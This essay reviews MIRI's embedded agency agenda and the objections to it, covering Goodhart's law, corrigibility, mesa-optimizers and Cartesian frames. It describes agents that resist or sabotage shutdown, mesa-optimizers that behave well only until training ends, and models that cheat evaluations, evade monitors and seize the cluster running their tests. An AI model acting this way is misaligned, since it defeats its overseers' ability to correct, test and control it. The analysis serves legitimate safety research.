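- Extremal: strong selection reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. The tallest people alive often have illnesses that make it hard for them to run.
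- Adversarial: another agent manipulates the proxy. If players learn that the coach selects by height, some will wear thick soles.

Better statistics can help with the regressional form. Suppose an option's true value $y$ usually lies within a few points of zero, and a gauge shows $y + 10$ or $y - 10$ with equal probability. One option reads 10.5 and another reads −8. Someone who picks the higher reading gets an option worth about 0.5, while a Bayesian picks the other, which is worth about 2. But the Bayesian needs a prior that covers the truth, so this remedy depends on realizability. The causal form requires counterfactuals, which links it to decision theory.

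For the extremal form, Jessica Taylor proposed a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best few per cent of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the best one. If the proxy's average error over the trusted set is at most $c$, and the agent picks from the top fraction $f$, its expected overestimate is at most $c/f$. Selecting more strictly therefore brings more risk: with $c = 0.001$, the bound is 0.1 when picking from the top 1% and 1 when picking from the top 0.1%. The method also requires someone to supply the trusted set and know $c$.

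### Corrigibility

A corrigible agent lets its programmers change it or switch it off. Most agents have a reason to resist, because their present goals would likely suffer if a modified successor pursued different ones. An agent penalized for deception may learn to avoid only what its programmers defined as deception. Uncertainty about values does not solve the problem either, since the agent may protect a faulty method of resolving that uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein want a form of reasoning that gives the agent no motive to deceive.

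The standard toy case is a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses it, without trying to cause or prevent the pressing. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference is a partial solution that compensates the agent for shutting down. If an agent expects a utility of 100 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, it has a motive to disable the button. Crediting it with an extra 100 whenever somebody presses the button removes that motive. But if a wire in the button breaks, and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1, the agent will leave it broken, because it expects 100 whether or not the button works.

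Soares and Fallenstein wrote in their agenda that a formal account of corrigibility "remains elusive". Demski and Garrabrant's revised text of August 2020 still lists the problem as open. An alternative is an agent that tries to have little effect on the world, but this is hard to define without a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. The agent's memory is physical, so it changes the world whenever it thinks, and a rule that confines it to its own hardware would still let it use its circuit board as a radio.

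### Adversaries inside the agent

Subsystem alignment has no counterpart in the 2014 agenda. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to measure its success. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it can improve its measured success by deceiving the part that forms beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant recommend designs that do not rely on the parts being equally powerful.

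An agent may also create conflicts by dividing up its work. A system for building houses might delegate the staircase to a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs. The subsystem's goal should take the rest of the house into account, but giving it the full goal of building the house would make it a second house-builder.

Search is the harder case, because machine learning finds programs by testing a huge number of possibilities, and a sufficiently good program may itself search for ways to achieve something. Evan Hubinger and others described this problem in detail in 2019 and called such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its goal has to produce good results in training, but need not match the goal of the search that found it. Natural selection, for example, favoured reproduction but produced people who want many other things. A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might behave well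 until training ended and then pursue its own goal.

Demski and Garrabrant show with a simple argument that testing cannot rule this out. Suppose we need a program that prints only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code.

1. Some programs of length $L$ print a 0 eventually. Let $BB(L)$ be the longest that any of them runs before doing so.
2. To be certain about an unknown program of length $L$, we have to watch it for at least that long.
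3. $BB(L)$ is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function.
4. There are only $2^L$ programs of length $L$, so even if all the others fail at once, the average wait is at least $BB(L)/2^L$. This also outgrows every computable function.

Requiring the program to be fast does not help, since a slightly longer program can still wait a very long time. The argument proves that watching the output of arbitrary programs cannot give certainty. It leaves open how often training produces such programs, and it does not apply to methods that examine the code.

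### One problem or several?

Demski and Garrabrant insist that their four groups are subproblems of a single concept. If so, progress on one group should often help with another, but so far it has only sometimes done so.

Löb's theorem, which makes one agent take the five dollars and stops another from trusting its successor, can also lead programs to cooperate. Mihály Bárász and others studied programs that play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and defects otherwise. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement that both cooperate would be true. By Löb's theorem, that statement therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate. Neither can be exploited as long as its proof system is sound.

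Reflective oracles are a clearer case of a solution that carried over from one problem to another, from players who predict each other to agents that predict themselves. Meulemans and colleagues combined both kinds of prediction, but their agents follow evidential decision theory and so are presumably also vulnerable to the share-scandal scheme. Logical induction likewise helped with self-trust but not with counterfactuals.

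Other solutions have made a related problem harder. Updateless decision theory leaves all the planning to an agent's less informed earlier self. A quantilizer limits the effects of Goodhart's law but has no particular reason to build another quantilizer, so the first successor it builds may lack its caution.

The entries also probably don't all result from being embedded. An agent with fixed senses and actions can still have an ontological crisis, as in de Blanc's corridor, or put a photograph in front of its camera, as in Soares's example. Goodhart's law comes from his writing about monetary policy. The problems that involve self-prediction do seem unified, since one idea has repeatedly helped with several of them. Value learning and corrigibility share obstacles with the rest, particularly the lack of a true hypothesis, but they have gained much less from such ideas and so far have not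 shared solutions with the other problems.

### Moving the boundary

Later work has mostly changed how theorists describe the boundary between agent and world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat it as one of many ways to divide the same world. Given a set $W$ of possible worlds, a Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of acts, a set $E$ of states of the environment, and a function

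$$\cdot : A \times E \to W$$

that gives the world resulting from each pair. Searcher, the program that overheated in the Heating Up game, shows what this adds. If a controller can either search for the answer or grab one prize, and the cooling fan belongs to the environment, the frame is

| | Fan low | Fan high |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0 prizes | 10 prizes |
| Grab | 1 prize | 1 prize |

If the fan belongs to the agent, there are four acts and only one state of the environment. Two of the acts win exactly one prize, and they count as the same act in the theory because they lead to the same world. They would be different acts if the description of the worlds also included the fan's noise. Garrabrant and colleagues define maps between frames that let one move between such descriptions and compare what the agent can do in each.

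Nobody then has to decide which of these is the real agent. But within any frame, the agent is still separate from its environment and free to choose any act. The five-and-ten problem remains because someone must still specify the outcomes of acts that the agent provably will not take.

The frames also make the claim of unity more precise. A sales department is a subagent of its company, and Alice, after promising to hide her card, is a subagent of her earlier self because she has fewer options. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* argues that these are one concept and supports this with a single simple definition. Garrabrant recalls there that his early drafts of "Embedded Agency" had the word "subagent" in the titles of both the delegation and subsystem sections. The definition describes what agents can do but not what they want. Garrabrant and colleagues hope the framework will help answer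 whether a company's members share its values and how much misalignment it can survive.

Garrabrant presents his next theory in MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021). Methods for inferring causes usually start from given variables, such as a patient's dose and temperature. A factored set instead lets one infer causal relations while considering different ways of describing outcomes by their features. As the Alignment Newsletter explains, "agent" and "environment" can then be two features that together determine the world, rather than something the theorist has to assume.

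*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) instead starts with the environment, which it models as a universal computer that runs the agent as one of its computations. It uses the same computer to measure complexity. This gives a principled way to choose the universal machine, a choice that was arbitrary in Solomonoff's theory, though the agent still has to learn about an environment it did not choose.

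In systems built on language models, engineers decide where the boundary goes. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes these agents as a learned core connected through text to an engineered program, which holds much of the state and rules that control what the agent does. This separation makes the parts easier to replace and govern, but it can also create bottlenecks and make the agent sensitive to details of the interface. The paper contrasts these agents with integrated ones, which lack this division, and describes the choice as a trade-off among autonomy, robustness and oversight. The boundary is weaker than Alexei's because the engineered program runs on a physical computer in the same world as the agent, and the separation lasts only as long as the agent can't alter that program.

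## Why MIRI held that this matters for safe AI, and the objections

Someone could find all these problems interesting and still doubt that solving them would make any AI system safer. Soares gave MIRI's argument for a connection at the end of his 2015 report on realistic world-models. Soares's argument has four premises:

1. Testing alone cannot guarantee that a smarter-than-human system is highly reliable.
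2. To justify high confidence in such a system, its builders need a theoretical understanding of the formal problem they want it to solve.
3. That problem is an embedded one, because a real system has to reason about a universe that computes it and supplies its parts.
4. Formalizing the problem will yield useful conceptual tools, as formalizing Solomonoff's problem did.

He concluded that working on these questions now should make highly reliable systems easier to design later. He claimed that people who built a powerful AI without the theory would find it hard to justify much confidence in the result, not that building one would be impossible. Because he thought a misaligned system smarter than people could be catastrophic, he wanted far more confidence than engineers usually have in software.

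### What testing can establish

If engineers give a system 10,000 randomly chosen tasks and see no serious failure, they can be 95% confident that the serious failure rate on such tasks is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that handles a million tasks a day could still fail 300 times a day. The estimate also assumes that later tasks resemble the test tasks. An agent that behaves well until it has a good chance of seizing its reward channel will pass every test that doesn't offer it that chance.

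The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects this kind of worry. As Rice and Manheim (2022) summarize his view in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, people competent enough to design an advanced AI would also be competent enough to test it, and an AI intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe would understand the nuances of its instructions. The first argument assumes that a suitable test exists, which is the point in dispute. The second doesn't account for Soares and Fallenstein's observation that a system can understand what its operators want without sharing their goals.

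A better objection accepts Soares's first premise, that developers need something besides testing, but holds that many kinds of research could provide it, not only a theory of agents. Developers can also examine a system's internal workings, limit its access, and release it in stages. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, agrees that good average behaviour gives little assurance if an attacker can push a model into rare but unsafe states. Its proposals include training against worst cases, bounds on how much harm an adversary could cause, and systems that decline a task when they are unsure. None of these requires a solution to the five-and-ten problem.

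### Theory, trial and error

People built useful steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot explained, in 1824, what limits their efficiency. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that natural selection produced human brains without any theory. These examples show that trial and error can produce something that works, which is not enough to refute the second premise. Many boilers exploded, and engineers learned from the explosions, but Soares was concerned with systems whose first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct them. If failures instead start small and people can recover from them, experience could justify a good deal of confidence without a theory of the whole problem. The second premise therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the early failures are likely to be.

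Soares used prediction as an example. He thought it would be difficult to build highly reliable methods for predicting computable sequences without concepts such as a simplicity prior. Language models now predict text extremely well, though their developers did not derive them from Solomonoff's theory. Soares could reply that nobody can predict where these models will fail, so they are capable but not reliable in his sense.

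The third premise is hard to deny as a description of real machines, but a theory can leave out something real and still be accurate enough to use. An astronomer can predict an eclipse without accounting for her telescope's gravity, and a chatbot that receives and returns text fits Hutter's cycle of observations and actions quite well. Demski and Garrabrant answer that the separation between agent and world is an approximation that becomes less accurate as systems get smarter. A more capable system has more ways to affect its own memory, its hardware and the people who evaluate it, so the effects that a dualistic theory ignores matter more.

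### Four different claims

People who defend this research often mean different things when they call it useful. Rice and Manheim distinguish four claims about MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs, the part of its technical agenda that includes most of the problems of embedded agency.

| Claim | What the research must achieve | Who has argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insights that are relevant to safety | Wei Dai |
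| Deconfusion | Less confusion about agency, with or without a finished theory | Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger, Demski |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build a safe system from the ground up | Demski, who thinks it is possible |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | Wentworth |

The first claim is easy to defend because it doesn't compare this research with anything else. Dai, for example, thinks decision theory can help people understand how flawed decision-making might cause an AI to fail. The other three claims are much stronger. According to Rice and Manheim, each implies that this is the most important kind of safety research and that nobody can align smarter-than-human systems without it.

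The last two claims differ in how many systems a theory must cover. Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand at least one advanced AI system well enough to predict satisfactorily how it will act, so that builders can choose to build that system. Prediction requires a theory that does this for every advanced AI system, including any that companies produce by methods they don't understand. The first theory would be easier to find, but it would help only if somebody used it to build an AI before a less careful developer finished a different one.

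Rice and Manheim also write the conditions under which the research deserves priority as a logical formula. With letters for their conditions, it is

$$A \wedge \neg M \wedge \big(D \vee (E \wedge H) \vee P\big)$$

$A$ means that AI safety matters, and $M$ that safety research on machine learning is promising. $D$ means that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help to align AI, $E$ that a precise theory exists to be found, $H$ that such a theory would help, and $P$ that a theory could predict arbitrary agents. Only one of the three alternatives in the large brackets has to be true, but $\neg M$ has to be true in every case. A defender of MIRI's research must therefore also show that a large and varied body of other work is unlikely to succeed.

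This is a condition for giving the research priority, and much weaker conditions would justify some funding. If work on machine learning has a 70% chance of being sufficient, and better theory would lead to success in one in ten of the remaining cases, the theory would raise the overall chance of success from 70% to 73%, even though the machine learning work was more promising. Rice and Manheim report that most people in the debate agree on the value of pursuing several approaches.

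Soares's 2015 argument doesn't fit neatly into the table. He wrote of the formal problem that a practical system should solve, which suggests precise specification, but he also hoped for conceptual tools, which suggests deconfusion. By 2017 he had stated the deconfusion argument more clearly and was no longer matching each open problem to a particular danger. In a passage that Rice and Manheim reproduce, he expected a basic understanding of something like counterfactual reasoning to improve people's general understanding of the first very capable systems, and so to help with many kinds of failure at once.

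### Curiosity and the rocket analogy

Yudkowsky defended deconfusion in a 2018 dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. It is set in a world where people want to send a rocket to the Moon but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. A mathematician is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. A sceptic points out that nobody plans to travel by cannonball. The mathematician answers that people who can't solve the problem for a cannonball, with no air resistance or fuel to worry about, don't yet know how to aim a rocket.

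This is a good defence of studying idealized agents. It answers the complaint that no real AI will search for proofs about a five-dollar bill, since the example is meant to expose a gap in the theory. But readers of the dialogue know that orbits obey simple laws and that Newton found them. One of the main disagreements between MIRI and its critics is whether agency has laws of this kind.

Demski and Garrabrant rely less on the danger from AI in their argument. At the end of "Embedded Agency", they say they have presented the problems as an intellectual puzzle and have not tried to settle how far safe AI depends on them. They worry that today's basic concepts of agency stop working once the agent is part of the world. They think it would be bad if developers still used those concepts to build very powerful systems, and they doubt that people will correct the concepts in the ordinary course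 of making AI more capable. They mostly don't connect particular problems with particular accidents, and they don't expect future systems to reason in formal logic or to fail by being too Bayesian.

In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the lead of MIRI's agent foundations team describes the work as a refactoring of older questions. The comment also compares this research to science and most other alignment work to engineering. On this view, other researchers start from a plan for safe AI, look for flaws and try to fix them, while the agent foundations team tries to build up understanding until the problem looks easier.

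The comment illustrates the difference with a puzzle that Garrabrant gave to Evan Hubinger. A fixed number of very simple robots, which can communicate only with others nearby, have to get through any maze. Hubinger proposed a solution, looked for a maze that defeated it, repaired the solution and tried again. Garrabrant instead proved everything he could about such robots until he had proved that some method worked.

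The advantage of working forwards is that the results may still apply after a large change in how people build AI. But it takes longer to produce anything developers can use, and the team's lead accepted that the research was more likely to help if advanced AI was still a long way off. According to the comment, the team was trying to find out what else a solution to the alignment problem would require.

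### Is there a precise theory to find?

Richard Ngo named the disputed assumption in a 2018 post, *Realism about rationality*. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum, which has an exact definition and obeys simple laws, or more like evolutionary fitness, a useful idea whose application depends on a great deal of biological detail. If intelligence is like fitness, even excellent theorists may never find anything comparable to Newton's laws.

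Christiano has expressed a similar doubt. Rice and Manheim cite a summary of his views from 2017, according to which the details of good reasoning are probably "messy". Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to build on. An imprecise theory can help people who apply it directly, but its errors accumulate when they build a second theory on it and then use the second to design a system. If each of four steps is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right 66% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 99.6%. Rice and Manheim use economics to illustrate what precision would allow: a successful theory would lead from individual preferences to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions.

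Demski replies that he doesn't think "there's a true rationality out there in the world". He works on agent foundations because he is still confused about agency after conceding this, and because AI safety seems fairly hopeless to him while people are so confused. This partly answers Ngo, since people can be less confused about fitness than they used to be without having a theory of it as precise as those in physics. Shah's objection is harder to answer, because a less confused researcher still needs some way to use better concepts to build a safer machine.

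MIRI's results so far don't settle the question. Logical induction is the best evidence for a precise theory, because a single criterion about traders implies ten properties that earlier researchers had wanted separately. Research on counterfactuals has produced nothing comparable, despite at least as much effort.

### Would developers be able to use it?

Daniel Dewey, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, raised a different objection in 2017. AIXI and Solomonoff induction are precise theories very close to the kind MIRI wanted, but it seemed to him that they had not been applicable to real AI systems. He suspected that more theories of this type would also be too demanding for practical use. His objection directly challenges Soares's fourth premise, where Soares uses Solomonoff's work as his example of success.

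Open Philanthropy had reached a similar verdict the year before. After asking technical advisers to review MIRI's papers, it concluded that the agenda had made limited progress and had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It still gave MIRI \$500,000. In 2017 it made a larger grant, partly because an outside expert in machine learning had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

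Soares and Dewey partly disagree about what counts as a use. Soares credits Solomonoff with Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior, which people use to think about prediction, while Dewey was looking for methods that work in a practical system. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2016 how ideas of the first kind could lead to practical methods. He expected anything that carries over to a real AI to have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, just as the central idea of causal models is much simpler than the theorems Judea Pearl proved about them. On this view, most of the complicated mathematics will never carry over, and its main benefit is to state the problems clearly enough for others to see that they are open. That is a reasonable account of how theory helps, but it makes the agenda's progress hard to judge, because nobody can tell in advance which simple idea will matter.

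Dai worries that a better theory of reasoning could also help people build more capable AI, leaving less time to make it safe. He has given this as a reason he no longer works on decision theory.

### Systems that nobody designed

Soares's second premise suggests that engineers understand a problem and then design a system to solve it. But developers now choose a neural network's general structure, its data and a way of scoring its output. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps to improve the score. Soares himself told Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* (2025) that such systems are grown rather than built. People understand the process that adjusts the parameters, but not how the resulting machine carries on a conversation. If it threatens a journalist, there is no faulty line of code to correct.

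A theory of the ideal agent has no obvious place in this process, because nobody writes the agent's reasoning. Developers need to know which program the training will produce. UK AISI points out that infinitely many functions fit any set of training data and differ on other inputs. The one a model learns depends on its inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some functions rather than others. These come partly from the model's structure, the training procedure and the order of the data. The institute wants a theory that could forecast when a model is likely to start scheming, so that developers could intervene during training. It says that without a theory of training, developers are proceeding by trial and error. This is close to Soares's second premise, but UK AISI is calling for a theory of learning, not of rational agency.

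Wentworth compares the theory of agency he wants to statistical mechanics. In principle, physicists could calculate the behaviour of a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice they need a theory of quantities such as temperature and pressure. A theory of agency might likewise predict what a trained network will do from a few facts about its goals and beliefs, without tracking every parameter. Nobody has such a theory, and Wentworth's work with Lorell on natural latents covers only a small part of what it would need.

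The objection is very strong against building a safe system from the ground up, since the leading developers don't build their systems that way. It is weaker against deconfusion, because someone who examines a trained model still has to decide what it would mean for the model to have a goal, where the model ends and its tools begin, and what it could have done differently. Researchers can get these questions wrong even with complete access to the parameters.

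### What recent systems show

When Soares described an agent that puts a photograph in front of its camera, he had to rely on a thought experiment and a circuit that artificial evolution had turned into a radio. There is now evidence from advanced AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, reported in June and August 2026 on models that cheat on tasks or act on their own evaluation. In lectures he published with Wiblin in November 2026, Christiano argued that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano considers the available remedies promising but partial.

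A made-up example shows why the last finding is a problem for testing. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of crude cheating and 10% of subtle cheating. A model cheats crudely on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 cases. After further training, the model cheats crudely on 20 tasks and subtly on 60. The monitor now catches 16 crude cases and 6 subtle ones. Detected cheating has fallen by almost three quarters, but actual cheating has fallen by only a fifth.

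In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, the agents eventually took over the cluster of computers that ran their evaluation. He thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. METR concluded in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

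These cases support part of MIRI's argument. They show that systems in actual use can score highly without producing the result the score's designers intended. The Hugging Face incident also supports the third premise, because the agents could access the machinery evaluating them. A theory that places the evaluator outside the agent's world would leave out this access, which made the incident possible.

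But the evidence bears mostly on two of MIRI's problems, Goodhart's law and goals that refer to observations, which can cause trouble even for an agent that is clearly separated from its environment. None of these incidents involved an agent that proved something false about an action it would not take, or one that failed to trust its successor because it lacked a proof. Such difficulties may appear only in more capable systems, or only in the formal models.

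The incidents also do not show that formal theory is the remedy. People noticed the cheating without using a theory of embedded agency, and better isolation, monitoring and scoring may reduce it. Christiano's own conclusion is mainly about policy. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop quickly when it matters. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one half if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he calls any such figure a subjective opinion with no quantitative model behind it.

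### How MIRI changed course

MIRI changed its strategy twice, and the two changes concerned different research. In 2017 it had started a second programme, most of it unpublished, alongside its work on agent foundations. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares described the part of this programme he found most exciting. It sought new, practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on machine learning by gradient descent. If it had worked, it might have answered the objection that nobody designs modern systems. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* said that the institute was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches with a better chance of success.

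*MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, a short summary of the same announcement, names Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism as the institute's most interesting public research of the year, so the announcement was not a judgment against embedded agency. The failure does count against the hope of building a safe system on entirely new foundations, but outsiders can't judge how much because they have seen so little of the research.

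The second change ended the agent foundations team. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and supported it within the institute, but as AI advanced rapidly, they became increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own funding through MIRI, but decided it was better to part ways. By then, MIRI's main public message was that governments urgently needed to shut down development of the most advanced AI and build an "off-switch" for it.

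The newsletter praised the team's work and did not say that the problems were unimportant. It gave time as the reason, which fits the earlier comment that the research would help most if advanced AI was far away. MIRI's leaders seem to have kept the first two of Soares's premises and drawn a different conclusion from them. If nobody can justify confidence in a smarter-than-human system without understanding it, and that understanding won't arrive soon enough, then people should stop building such systems. Critics who had doubted that the theory would be ready in time can fairly say that MIRI came to agree with them on that point.

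### Where the research continues

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been without a job for just over a month and expected to continue much the same research. His main programme was the work on tiling that led to the theorems on trust he published with colleagues in 2025. He considered confusion about concepts such as human values the bottleneck in AI safety, and planned to keep working on that too.

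Demski also hoped to work more openly. MIRI had kept some of its research secret, partly because it shared Dai's concern about advancing AI. Demski agreed that some research should be secret, but his experience had left him feeling burned out. Researchers who work in secret get less criticism and fewer suggestions, which he thought slowed them down considerably. He also found it hard to see how secret work would improve the future. The idea at MIRI had always been that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what.

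Other parts of the research now continue outside MIRI. Hutter and his colleagues, many of them at Google, are working on reflective oracles and agents that predict themselves. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center again, and the introduction to his lectures describes the center's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. Unlike MIRI's work, it starts by looking for explanations of trained networks, but it also aims at a kind of understanding that testing can't provide.

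UK AISI's agenda includes an open problem that comes from Kosoy's work. The goal is to prove guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware of today's largest AI systems, so that proofs of alignment would apply to real systems and not to stand-ins such as Solomonoff's predictor. This requires a preference for simple hypotheses under which the time needed to find the best plan, and to calculate how much reward an agent loses while it is still learning, should grow only as a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. Another question on the agenda concerns agents that can run programs of their own, as current systems do when they execute code or call other models. The goal there is a method by which such an agent could learn what its internal computations do, with a proven limit on its errors.
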